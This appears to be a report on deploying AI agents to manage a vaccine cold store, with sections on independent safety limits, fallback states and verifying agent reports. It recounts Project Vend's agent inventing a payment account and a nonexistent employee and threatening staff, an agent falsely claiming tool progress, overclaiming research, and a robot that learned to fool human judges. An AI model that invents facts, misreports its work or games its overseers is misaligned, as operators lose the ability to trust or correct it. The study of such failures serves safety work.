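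This is compatible with the instability that Long and colleagues found. Jiang and colleagues measured how much orders varied within a game and compared the result with people, while Long and colleagues repeated a game with identical demand to see whether the agents would produce the same result, so an agent can pass the first test and fail the second. Jiang and colleagues also drew demand from a fixed range throughout, whereas in the other study it doubled in week five, and the agents had to decide whether to raise their orders in response.

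The two teams do disagree about whether sharing information helps. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, showing every agent the stock and unfilled orders of all four companies reduced the variance of orders with all four models. Long and colleagues found that sharing stock levels or goods on order helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse, while sharing current customer demand lowered costs for every model they reported. One possible reason for the disagreement is that Jiang and colleagues' prompt with the extra information also asked for "globally optimal decisions", which may have contributed to the improvement.

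Jiang and colleagues also found that giving a stronger model to just one company other than the retailer increased the variance of orders. So if its suppliers' agents respond badly to the orders they receive, the health service could upgrade its own agent and still not get a steadier supply.

### Project Vend

Running a real shop involves problems that the Beer Game leaves out, such as choosing what to sell, dealing with customers and keeping accurate records. In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers. Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler and sent people to fill the shelves.

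Claudius found suppliers quickly and reordered when stock ran low, but it lost money. It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, then sold them at a loss. Customers talked it into giving them discounts and free goods. For a time it told them to send payments to an account it had made up. It also reported discussing restocking with "Sarah", a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service.

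Claudius did not always stick to corrections. After an employee questioned giving a staff discount when almost every customer was staff, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that the shop largely stopped having loss-making weeks in the second phase. Newer models ran it, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item. New procedures required Claudius to look up the price and delivery time before quoting either, and Anthropic counts these procedures among the changes that helped most. Nobody can say how much each change contributed, because the models, tools and instructions all changed and staff had also grown tired of haggling.

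A second agent, given the role of chief executive, helped little. It cut discounts by about 80% but tripled refunds, and it approved about eight times as many requests to treat customers leniently as it refused. It ran on the same model as Claudius and, as Anthropic notes, shared many of its blind spots. When an employee proposed a contract that would set the price of January's onions in advance, both agents were ready to agree. Another employee stopped them by pointing out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

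Claudius still could not pay suppliers, so a person had to approve every purchase. The better results of the second phase are therefore stronger evidence of how the agent performs under supervision than of how it would perform alone.

### A shop and a café with human staff

Andon Labs went further in April 2026 with Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. The company signed a three-year lease and left the rest to an agent called Luna, according to blooloop's *Andon Market*. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and restock. The two full-time workers are formally employed by Andon Labs with guaranteed pay, according to Fortune (2026), so a bad decision by Luna should not cost them their wages.

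Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports one mistake, over-ordering, in its headline. Particle.news' *AI Bot Luna Runs a San Francisco Store in Live Retail Experiment*, a brief summary of other coverage, adds that Luna once failed to schedule a worker for a day. Neither mistake is serious in a gift shop, where surplus candles can be stored without spoiling. The health service would find surplus vaccine harder to store, and a delivery could be left in the sun if no one was scheduled to work that day.

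Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* reports that an agent called Mona handled permits, the menu, suppliers, daily restocking and hiring at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first weeks. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, until they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes spoiled too fast, it bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

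By May 2026 the café had made more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of its original budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). New cafés have high startup costs, so these figures are weak evidence about Mona's skill.

The egg order was a different kind of mistake from the ones in the Beer Game, where the agent only chooses how much of a single product to order. A limit on quantity or spending would have let it through, because 120 eggs might be a sensible order for a café with a stove, which this one lacked. The health service's agent could similarly order the right number of doses of a vaccine that needs a colder freezer than the store has. To catch this, the operator can give the ordering software a list of what the store can keep and have it refuse anything else.

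### The count behind the order

Even a good ordering rule needs a correct count of the stock. Starbucks introduced an automated counting system across its North American stores in September 2025 and withdrew it in May 2026. The system's task was narrower than Claudius's or Mona's. Employees pointed a tablet at the shelves, and software from NomadGo used the tablet's camera and laser sensor to count milk, syrups and other ingredients.

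NomadGo claimed that its inventory system was 99% accurate and counted up to eight times faster than people counting by hand when it launched in more than 11,000 Starbucks stores, according to Restaurant Technology News' *Why Starbucks Was Right to Pull the Plug on Its AI Inventory* (2026). In use, the system often miscounted or mislabelled items, Fortune (2026) reported when Starbucks confirmed the withdrawal. The program had been in testing for years before the national launch, Cunningham (2026) reported for Reuters.

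Employees noticed the errors because they handled the goods. In feedback that Starbucks shared and Quartz quoted, one employee thanked the company for ending the system and wrote that "the execution was proving difficult". NomadGo responded that it was continuously learning from such feedback. Starbucks did not wait for a better version and told stores to count milk and drink ingredients the same way as their other stock, which meant by hand, according to an internal memo quoted in The Next Web's *Starbucks pulls its AI inventory tool nine months in*.

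A miscount also makes orders swing. Suppose a camera in the cold store counts 10 boxes too few on Monday and counts correctly on Tuesday. Under the order-up-to rule, the agent buys 10 boxes too many on Monday. On Tuesday the surplus is included in the goods on order, so the agent buys 10 too few. If the errors are independent from day to day and have variance s², they add 2s² to the variance of the orders, even when the agent applies the rule perfectly. The supplier sees swings unrelated to how much vaccine the clinics use.

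If a café's stock records list milk that isn't there, a barista will reach for it and find the error the same day. In a vaccine store, a box might go untouched for weeks, so the health service would have to schedule hand counts and compare them with the agent's records.

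## Setting limits that hold whatever the agent does

An operator can correct a wrong stock record with a hand count, but cannot restore a vaccine that has frozen. To prevent irreversible harm, the operator has to block the command before it takes effect, and the block has to work even when the agent is mistaken or an intruder controls it. The operator therefore needs to know which commands could do harm, how far the agent may use each one, and what safeguard outside the agent will stop a harmful command.

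### From harms to commands

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding dangerous commands before anyone gives them. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) begins with losses, which are outcomes the people involved are unwilling to accept. In the cold store, these might be a patient receiving a vaccine that no longer works and a clinic having no vaccine to give.

The analyst then lists the hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that the operator can control and that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. Vaccine stored outside 2 to 8 °C is a hazard, and so is a batch on its way to clinics with an unknown temperature history. A heatwave is not, because the health service cannot prevent one. The analyst reverses each hazard to get a constraint, such as "the store must keep vaccine between 2 and 8 °C".

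Next, the analyst draws a diagram of who controls what. The cold store's agent sends setpoints to the controller, orders to suppliers and instructions to staff, and it receives readings, invoices and messages. For each command on the diagram, the analyst looks for four ways it could lead to a hazard. For the command "write a new setpoint", they might be:

- The agent fails to give the command when the room needs it. A long delivery begins on a hot day, and the agent leaves the setpoint at 6 °C.
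- The agent gives the command when it does harm. It writes −2 °C while vials stand beside the cold-air outlet.
- The agent gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order. It lowers the setpoint again before the first change has taken effect.
- The command stays in force too long or ends too soon. The agent leaves a low setpoint in place overnight, and the shelf by the outlet gradually falls below 2 °C.

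Every entry must state the context in which a command is dangerous, because engineers would never have included a command that was always dangerous. Leveson and Thomas also keep an entry on the list when a safeguard already exists, since the safeguard may fail. A health service with backup cooling would still list the agent's failure to lower the setpoint.

The method works even when no part is broken. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that a loss can occur while every component in a control loop is operating properly. The vials that froze beside the outlet are an example.

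Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) explain in *RL-STPA* that ordinary STPA is harder to apply to learned controllers because it examines individual commands and the reasons for them, and a neural network's reasons are spread over all its parameters. They instead divide the task into phases and test the controller in each phase under disturbances. For a simulated delivery drone, the phases were flying to the site, avoiding obstacles and landing, and the planned disturbances included sensor noise, delayed commands and wind of up to 40 mph. The results show the conditions in which the controller performs safely and guide further training, but the researchers acknowledge that the method gives no formal guarantee.

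The cold store's phases might be a quiet night, a delivery, a defrost and a power cut. Its language-model agent can act only through its list of tools, which makes this analysis easier. The analyst may be unable to predict why the agent would write −2 °C, but can see that the tool accepts the value.

### Sorting the commands

The operator can then sort the commands by how severe the worst result would be and whether anyone could reverse it in time. Many commands can be reversed only for a while. The health service can cancel an order until the supplier ships it, and can recall a vaccine until a nurse injects it.

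| Agent's authority | Commands it covers | Examples in the cold store |
|---|---|---|
| Acts alone | The worst result is minor, or staff can reverse it before it does harm | Set 4 to 6 °C; reorder a usual quantity; put a delivery in refrigerated quarantine |
| Acts within an independent limit | The result could be serious, but a device outside the agent can stop it in time | Set 3 to 4 °C before a long delivery |
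| Asks a person first | The result could be serious and nobody could reverse it | Release a batch to clinics; discard stock |
| Has no access | The command would weaken the limits themselves | Silence an alarm; change a cut-off temperature; disable the backup cooling |

Splitting a command can give the agent more freedom without adding risk. If "reject delivery" means throwing the box away, a person has to approve every rejection. If the health service splits the command into "quarantine" and "discard", the agent can quarantine a suspect box at once and a person can decide the next day whether to discard it.

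Small commands can also add up to a large one. An agent allowed to order 20 boxes at a time without asking could place 50 such orders in a week, so the limit has to cover the weekly total as well as each order.

An ordinary program between the agent and the equipment should enforce these classes by refusing any command outside them. If a limit is only a line in the agent's instructions, such as one forbidding setpoints below 3 °C, the agent may misread it or an attacker may override it.

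The operator can start by having a person approve every command the agent proposes. If the proposals do well in tests, the operator can let the agent issue commands with minor or reversible effects without approval. The agent should not issue more serious commands without approval until someone has tested the device that limits them. A new version of the agent should need approval again until it has passed the same tests.

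### Official advice on control without a person

CISA and its partner agencies advise operators to "limit active control" by AI "without a human in the loop". They also say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". This advice is part of their voluntary guidance on operational technology (OT), the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. Operators may have separate legal duties.

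One way to follow both pieces of advice is to divide the work. The agent chooses a setpoint to save electricity, and a separate device monitors the temperature and takes over if the room gets too warm. The language model then influences the cooling but does not determine what is safe. Releasing a vaccine batch to clinics is harder to divide this way, because the whole decision is whether the vaccine is fit for patients. This is another reason to keep requiring a person's approval for each release.

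The agencies warn that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before staff notice it. They recommend setting thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI, and planning how to bypass or replace the AI if it fails. They also warn that staff who rely on the AI may lose the skill to run the equipment by hand. If a health service plans to fall back on manual control, its staff therefore have to keep practising it.

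### An agent that can reboot a running process

An agent for defending industrial networks shows how difficult the sorting can be. For *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) recorded network traffic on a replica of a small plant with three supervisory computers and two water tanks, then trained the agent in a simulation that used those recordings. Every 30 seconds, the agent receives six counts of network packets and uses them to estimate how far an intruder has got. It can do nothing, reset one computer, reset one tank's control process, or reset everything. A reset reboots the target and changes its login details and network address. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* that the plant has to absorb the outage.

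In training, the agent lost 10 points for each 30-second period with a corrupted process. It lost 3 points for resetting a process and 2 for resetting a computer, so it lost 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12 points for a full reset. When the probability that a process is corrupted exceeds 3/10, leaving it alone for one more period loses more points on average than resetting it. If the agent resets at exactly 3/10, seven in ten resets will interrupt an uncorrupted process. A simple rule that Le and Stadler used for comparison sets its threshold this way. The learned agent also considers later periods, so it might act on weaker evidence.

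This may be a reasonable trade-off for a water tank that can stand idle for a minute. But the penalty for a reset is the same whatever the process is doing, and packet counts do not show whether a tank is about to overflow. In a chemical reactor, an interruption at the wrong moment could do more damage than the intruder.

Under the sorting above, the three kinds of reset need different authority:

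- Resetting one supervisory computer could be left to the agent. Staff lose a screen for a short time while the local controllers keep running.
- Resetting a process needs an independent limit, such as a level switch that permits the reset only when a pause would be harmless.
- Resetting everything removes the screens and stops the controllers together, so a person should approve it.

That approval may come too late. In Le and Stadler's model, an intruder can corrupt a process in as little as two and a half minutes by completing five successful steps. The operator would have to agree in advance on the conditions for a full reset, or accept that some attacks will succeed while the agent waits for approval.

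The best version of the agent did nearly as well as an ideal one that could see everything the intruder did. The researchers tested it only on the replica, with 20 runs against each of three attack strategies, and left operational safety for future work. Pogorelec adds that the agent's estimates rely on a model of the attacker's behavior. These results suggest that the agent can counter familiar intruders, but they don't show that a real plant could tolerate its resets.

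### Interlocks

The simplest independent limit is a hard-wired interlock, a switch that breaks a circuit when a physical quantity passes a fixed value. In the cold store, a thermostat on the coldest shelf could cut the compressor's power just before the shelf reaches 2 °C. The thermostat has no network connection, so neither the agent nor an intruder who controls the agent can command it to restore the power.

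The interlock should share as little as possible with the system it limits. *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* cites Canadian nuclear rules, which require safety systems to be completely separate from control systems. If the thermostat used the controller's sensor, a fault in that sensor could give both a false reading. A thermostat with its own sensor can still fail if that sensor gives a false reading.

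A second copy of the same software adds little protection. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical engineering work, reports that software faults shared by identical copies are a leading concern in nuclear control and that the established defence is to build the backup to a different design. Project Vend had a similar weakness when the agent acting as chief executive ran on the same model as the shopkeeper agent it supervised.

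### The simplex design

Cutting the compressor's power prevents freezing, but preventing warming requires equipment that keeps cooling. The simplex design, which *GURU* traces to work by Sha in 2001, uses a simple controller as a backup for a complex one. It has three parts:

- a complex controller that performs well but that nobody has fully verified, such as a learned agent;
- a simple controller whose behaviour engineers can analyse;
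- a monitor that decides which of the two controls the equipment.

The monitor only needs to check that the simple controller could still recover from the state the agent's command would produce. It does not need to check whether the command is the best one, or even a sensible one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as constraining the learned controller's authority instead of trying to verify the controller itself.

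A controller's region of attraction is the set of states from which the controller is certain to bring the system back to its target. The agent may act freely inside the simple controller's region, and the monitor takes over before the system leaves it.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built this design for a pendulum that a motor must keep upright and for a small wheeled rover. They ran the neural network and the safety functions on one chip, separated by a program called a hypervisor. The safety side held the monitor and the simple controller. It also handled the sensors and actuators, so the network's commands had to pass through it, and it could take over when the network responded too late. The backup prevented faults that the network would otherwise have caused.

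Using one chip for both parts saves space and power in a small robot, but both then depend on the same hardware. A cold store has room for a separate controller with its own power supply.

Nesti and colleagues warn that repeatedly switching between two controllers can make a system unstable. The usual remedy is to use different thresholds for taking control and returning it. In the cold store, the simple controller might take over at 6.7 °C and return control only after the room has stayed below 5.5 °C for half an hour.

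The simplex design also limits the agent's performance. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that the agent can use only the states from which engineers have shown that the backup can recover. If the engineers' estimate is too cautious, the monitor will interrupt the agent when there is no danger. The researchers' system for mobile robots can choose among several backups to suit the circumstances, which widens the range in which the learned controller may work. In their experiments, the system stayed safe when they introduced faults.

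### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function can adjust the agent's commands instead of replacing the agent. Engineers define a number h that measures the remaining safety margin. It is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. They then require every command to satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α·h

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes and α is a positive constant that the engineers choose. In words, the margin may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what remains. A margin that obeys this rule gets ever smaller without falling below zero.

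To apply the rule to a command, engineers need a model of how commands affect the system. If x is the system's state and u the command, a common model is dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)·u, where f describes what happens without a command and g the effect of the command. The condition becomes

∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)·u) ≥ −α·h(x)

where ∇h describes how the margin changes with each part of the state.

For the upper limit in the cold store, h = 8 − T, where T is the room temperature in °C. With α = 0.02 per minute, the room may warm by at most 0.02 × 3 = 0.06 °C a minute at 5 °C. At 7.5 °C the limit is 0.01 °C a minute, and at 8 °C the room must not warm at all. A second function, h = T − 2, covers the lower limit in the same way.

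When the agent's command would break the rule, a program called a safety filter finds the closest command that satisfies it. *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (2025) describes a similar filter for learned cooling control, which uses a model of heat flow to correct the agent's commands. That filter is expected to reduce violations but not eliminate them.

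The mathematical guarantee holds only while the model is accurate and a suitable command exists. If the compressor has broken down and the room is warming at 0.1 °C a minute, no setpoint can satisfy the rule at 5 °C. Jäger and colleagues note that the filter can also cause chattering, in which commands jump rapidly back and forth. A compressor that starts and stops every few seconds will soon wear out. Feng and colleagues propose measuring how often a machine satisfies its barrier condition and how quickly its hardware interlocks respond.

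### When the backup should take over

The simple form of the rule also assumes that a command takes effect immediately. Backup cooling takes time to start working, so the monitor in the cold store has to switch it on before the room reaches 8 °C.

Suppose the room warms by up to 0.1 °C a minute when the main cooling fails, the backup needs ten minutes to take effect, and the monitor's sensor can be wrong by 0.3 °C. The room could warm by 1 °C during those ten minutes, and at the start it could already be 0.3 °C warmer than the reading. The switching point is therefore

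8.0 − (0.1 × 10) − 0.3 = 6.7 °C

In the worst case, the sensor shows 6.7 °C when the room is at 7.0 °C, and the room reaches 8.0 °C just as the backup begins to work. This leaves no margin, so each number has to be a tested worst case, not an average. If the room can warm by 0.15 °C a minute with the door open in summer, the backup has to take over at 6.2 °C. If the monitor checks the sensor only every two minutes, the room can warm by another 0.2 °C, or 0.3 °C at the faster rate, before the monitor reacts.

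The lower limit of 2 °C needs a separate calculation. If the coldest shelf can cool by 0.2 °C a minute, the coil stays cold for two minutes after the compressor stops, and the thermostat has the same error of 0.3 °C, the interlock should cut the power at 2 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 2.7 °C.

With these limits, the agent can no longer save electricity by holding the room at 7.8 °C. It may still hold the room just below 6.7 °C, and then any long delivery will trigger the backup.

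### How often the agent relies on the limit

An agent that behaves this way makes an accident more likely even if the backup is as reliable as before. Suppose the backup has two dangerous failures per million hours that give no warning, and staff test it once a year. A failure can occur at any time between tests, so on average it stays hidden for half a year. The average fraction of time for which the backup is unavailable is

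failure rate × time between tests ÷ 2 = 0.000002 × 8,760 ÷ 2 = 0.00876

or about 0.9%.

Engineers use the word "demand" for an occasion when equipment needs a safety device. Here, a demand occurs when the vaccine will spoil unless the backup works. With one demand a year, at a random time, the health service should expect about 1 × 0.009 = 0.009 accidents a year, or roughly one every 114 years.

Now suppose the agent keeps the room so close to the limit that a demand occurs every week. The backup fails 0.000002 × 8,760 = 0.0175 times a year, and with weekly demands nearly every failure leads to an accident before the annual test. The expected number of accidents is therefore close to the backup's failure rate, about 0.018 a year, which is twice the earlier figure. Multiplying 0.00876 by 52 gives 0.46 accidents a year, which is too high because it counts the same failure many times, even though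 staff would find and repair the broken backup after the first accident.

Testing more often also helps much less when demands are frequent. With one demand a year, monthly tests cut the expected number of accidents from about 0.009 to 0.0007. With weekly demands, they cut it only from about 0.018 to 0.016, because the next demand usually arrives before the next test.

Demand frequency can also change a device's official rating. The functional-safety standard IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, with level 4 the strictest. For a device that faces at most one demand a year, the standard uses the probability of failure on demand, and level 2 covers probabilities from 0.001 to 0.01. For more frequent demands, it uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour, and level 1 covers rates from one in a million to one in 100,000. The same backup therefore falls within level 2 with one demand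 a year and level 1 with weekly demands. To earn a rating, a device must also meet the standard's requirements for how engineers design and check it.

The health service should therefore count every takeover, including those that cause no harm. It could deduct points from the agent's score for each one, narrow the range of setpoints the agent may choose, or suspend the agent after two takeovers in a month.

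### From advice to control in Google's data centres

Google's data centres are an early example of an operator giving up approval of each step. In 2016 a learned system began recommending cooling settings to staff. Google's reported 40% cut in cooling energy attracted wide interest. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) recounts that Lazic and colleagues later criticised the claim for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

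Staff found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that by 2018 the system was controlling the cooling directly. Every five minutes it received data from thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions and chose one expected to save energy while staying within the safety limits.

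Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards, several of which resemble the simplex design. The system discarded actions whose outcome was too uncertain and checked the rest against limits set by staff. The local control system then checked the chosen action against its own limits before carrying it out. If the AI violated a limit, the system switched smoothly to a neutral state, with ordinary rules available as a backup. Staff could also take over at any time.

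Energy efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline when the AI took direct control and about 30% better nine months later. Google had confined the AI to a narrow operating range, which reduced the savings. These are Google's own figures, and Gamble and Gao do not report how often the system had to hand back control. Lazic and colleagues documented a 17.9% cut in cooling costs at Google with model predictive control, which plans ahead using an explicit model of the equipment.

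DeepMind and Google then worked with Trane, a maker of building controls, to test reinforcement learning at a university and at a commercial complex with shops, homes and a clinic. For three months, the agent and Trane's rule-based controller ran the cooling on alternate days, and the researchers compared hours with similar weather and demand. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports that the agent saved about 9% and 13% of energy at the two sites.

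The agent had to obey 59 constraints on its commands and 24 on later sensor readings. The researchers could guarantee the first kind, because a program can refuse a forbidden command. For the second, a group of neural networks predicted what each command would do to the readings, and the agent considered only commands for which

average prediction + α × disagreement among the networks ≤ limit

This formula makes the agent cautious when the networks disagree, but it gives no protection when they agree on a wrong answer. The agent exceeded some limits on readings about as often as the rule-based controller, partly because the researchers had initially set some of those limits too tightly. Similarly, the health service can guarantee that the agent never writes a setpoint below 3 °C, but keeping every shelf above 2 °C also requires a device that responds to the shelf's temperature.

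Some combinations of the 59 command constraints left no permitted command. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the agent then hands control back to the existing rules. The survey counts the Trane work as evidence for reinforcement learning but notes that it consists of two field experiments, not a broad, lasting deployment. It excludes Google's data centres for lack of a public primary source confirming the method. However, Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, describe their core algorithm as similar to the one in those data centres, which is some evidence that Google used reinforcement learning there.

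### Choosing a safe state

Each of these limits needs a safe fallback state, and switching everything off is often the wrong one. If a cold store at 5 °C warms by 0.1 °C a minute after the cooling stops, it reaches 8 °C in half an hour. The Cruise car, by contrast, would have been safest staying where it had stopped, and its rule for moving out of traffic caused the harm.

Stopping a task partway can create dangers that neither finishing it nor never starting it would have caused. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends that operators approve exit states in advance for machines that may lose their authority. Suppose the health service suspends its agent while the door is open and half a delivery is on the loading dock. If all work stops, the boxes outside and the room both warm up. A better exit is to move the remaining boxes into refrigerated quarantine, close the door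 and accept nothing until a person has checked the batch.

To choose a safe state for the cooling, the health service can work out what each option would do if the agent, the network or the power failed:

- Switching off lets the room warm past 8 °C.
- Running the compressor at full power eventually freezes the vaccine.
- Keeping the agent's last setpoint is safe only if that setpoint was safe, and it might have been −2 °C.
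- Returning to a fixed setpoint of 5 °C on the ordinary controller keeps the vaccine safe while the power and compressor work.

The fixed setpoint is the best of these options if the agent or the network fails. A power cut requires another plan, such as a generator or insulated boxes with conditioned cold packs, and staff need to know how long that backup will protect the vaccine. Ordering also needs a fallback, because the clinics will eventually run out if the agent stops buying. The health service could return to a standing order based on recent use.

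Gill-Lakhowal distinguishes withdrawing authority from responding to a fault or hazard, because an action can be physically safe and still unauthorised. Existing industrial standards and safety functions may already define suitable exits, but operators should check that these cover what the agent does. He suggests withdrawing authority at random points during tests and comparing the machine's behaviour with the approved plan. Operators should also record how long the withdrawal takes to reach the actuator. If the cold store's agent has just written a setpoint of −2 °C, suspending the agent has no effect on the room until the controller receives a new setpoint.

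## Tracing a report back to the physical fact

The limits in the cold store work on commands. They cannot stop a nurse from injecting spoiled vaccine because the agent's acceptance report was wrong. To see how a report can go wrong, the health service can take one sentence and follow it back to the vials:

"Delivery 17 arrived at 5 °C and was accepted."

The sentence contains one claim about the world (the temperature) and one about the agent's own action (the acceptance). The temperature claim depends on a chain of links, and an error can enter at any of them: the vaccine itself, the probe, the wiring and driver, the software and model, the written report, and the reader.

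### From the vial to the probe

A logger's probe often senses the air in the box, and air warms and cools much faster than liquid in a vial. When an object moves into surroundings at a steady temperature Ts, its own temperature follows roughly

T(t) = Ts + (T0 − Ts)·e^(−t/τ)

where T0 is its starting temperature, t is the time since the move, and τ is the time it needs to close about 63% of the gap.

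Suppose a driver leaves the box in the sun until the probe reaches 25 °C and the vaccine 15 °C, then returns it to a compartment at 5 °C. Let τ be 5 minutes for the probe and 60 minutes for the vaccine. Half an hour later, the probe is at 5 + 20·e^(−6) = 5.0 °C, while the vaccine is at 5 + 10·e^(−0.5) = 11.1 °C. An agent that checks only the latest reading will accept the box. The logger's record of the whole journey would show the peak. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends placing the probe in a buffer, such as glycol or glass beads, so that it responds more like the vaccine.

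The probe may also have drifted with age. Staff can test it in a mixture of crushed ice and water, which stays at 0 °C. A reading of 3 °C in the mixture means the probe reads 3 °C too high, at least near freezing.

### From the probe to the log

Many industrial temperature probes contain a platinum element whose resistance is 100 ohms at 0 °C and rises by about 0.39 ohms per degree. In the simplest wiring, the electronics cannot separate the resistance of the probe from that of the cable. A corroded joint that adds 2 ohms then makes a batch at 0 °C appear to be at about 5 °C. Extra wires let the electronics subtract the cable's resistance.

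The driver, the program that fetches readings from the sensor, might apply the wrong scale or repeat the last value when the sensor stops responding. A time stamp from the moment of sensing exposes a repeated value, but one that the driver adds later does not.

Attackers can use the same path without tampering with the agent itself. *SensorGuard-RV* (Noori and Shepherd, 2026) describes how someone with access to a device's software or internal connections can replace readings or replay old ones. It cites a flaw in Bosch's SensorAPI, in which a malformed response from a fake or compromised sensor could corrupt the memory that holds the readings.

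### From the log to the reader

The software has to match each temperature reading to the right delivery. If two vans arrive together, it may record delivery 16's temperature under delivery 17. It may also report an hourly average that hides a ten-minute peak. An investigator can find both errors if the log keeps each raw reading with its time, the logger's identity and the delivery number.

The word "accepted" needs different evidence, because it describes a change in the stock system. Suppose the agent sends the command to accept the delivery and the connection drops before a reply arrives. If the agent assumes success, its report may be false. If it assumes failure and sends the command again, the stock system may count the boxes twice, and the agent will then order too little.

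*AGIBenchmark* (2026) recreates this situation in twelve groups of tasks. The first attempt at an operation returns an ambiguous reply, and the operation has taken effect in only one of the task's two versions. The benchmark scores the final state separately from unsupported claims, since an agent can reach the correct state by luck and still claim something it never checked. In the cold store, the agent should look up delivery 17 in the stock record before it writes "accepted" or tries again.

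Clinic staff may also read more into the sentence than it contains. A nurse who reads that the vaccine was at 5 °C on arrival could easily assume that it stayed cold throughout the journey. The health service can find such misunderstandings by asking staff what they conclude from a report. It can prevent some by having the agent include the highest and lowest readings and name any check it skipped.

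### Mistakes and inventions

In most of the faults so far, every part passed on what it received and nobody interfered. A model can also invent a claim that is not based on any reading or action. The same false sentence could also come from data that someone altered or replayed, or from an accurate reading of a scene that someone staged. The health service has to tell these cases apart because a check that catches one can miss another.

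An agent's invented details become more dangerous when it acts on them. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a travel-booking agent that twice claimed progress its tools had never shown, then created real calendar events from reservation details it had never seen. The cold store's agent might fill in 5 °C because most deliveries arrive at that temperature, then book the batch into stock. In an earlier case, Project Vend's shopkeeper agent made up a conversation with a nonexistent employee.

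An investigator can compare an agent's report with the record of what it did, without knowing why the model wrote the report. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to identify overclaiming, which it defines as reporting work that the record shows the agent did not do, such as reading a file it never opened. If the log for delivery 17 holds a reading of 5 °C and the vaccine was at 11 °C, the error arose before the reading reached the model. If the log holds no reading for that delivery, the model invented the number.

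### Stuxnet's recording

Checking a report against the log doesn't work if an attacker has falsified the log. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, did this at Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), by the industrial security specialist Ralph Langner, reconstructs the attack. One version of the worm infected the controllers that protected the centrifuges from excess pressure. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values, then replayed them in a loop while it closed valves and the pressure rose. The control-room screens and the alarm software received the recording, and the controllers' original program kept running on false inputs.

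Each replayed value had once been a real reading, so a check for implausible numbers would have found nothing. Someone could deceive the health service in the same way by resending the logger file from delivery 12 as the file for delivery 17.

Exact repetition would be one sign that old readings are being reused, because real readings fluctuate slightly and two journeys almost never produce the same long sequence. An attacker can avoid exact repetition by adding random noise. A reading that carries a signature and a counter is harder to reuse, because the receiver can reject a counter value it has already seen. Staff can also check something the attacker can't reach, such as a mechanical gauge.

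### Accurate readings of an arranged scene

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots from human judgements. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the clip that came closer to the goal. A model learned to predict their choices, and a learning algorithm adjusted the robot's behaviour to score well with that model. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

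The camera worked correctly and nobody had altered the video. The case can be explained without any intention to deceive, since the algorithm reinforced whatever looked like a grasp. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth, which solved the problem for that task. However, training still rewarded appearances wherever people could not see the difference.

The driver who carried the logger in a cool bag while the vaccine sat at 25 °C arranged a scene in this sense, and the agent could do the same. If the health service scored the agent on the temperatures of accepted deliveries, the agent might tell staff to leave each box beside the cold-air outlet for half an hour before reading the logger. The instruction would sound sensible and the readings would be accurate, but they would no longer show how warm the vaccine had been. Protecting the data on its way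 from the sensor does not prevent this, and Noori and Shepherd explicitly exclude manipulation of the physical quantity from what their design can stop.

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the general problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and people watch through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI's internal calculations might show that the diamond is gone, so people would like to train it to answer questions truthfully. But a model that reports this information and a model that predicts what a person would conclude from the video give the same answers in every case people can check, so they score equally well in training. Their answers differ only when the video fools the person.

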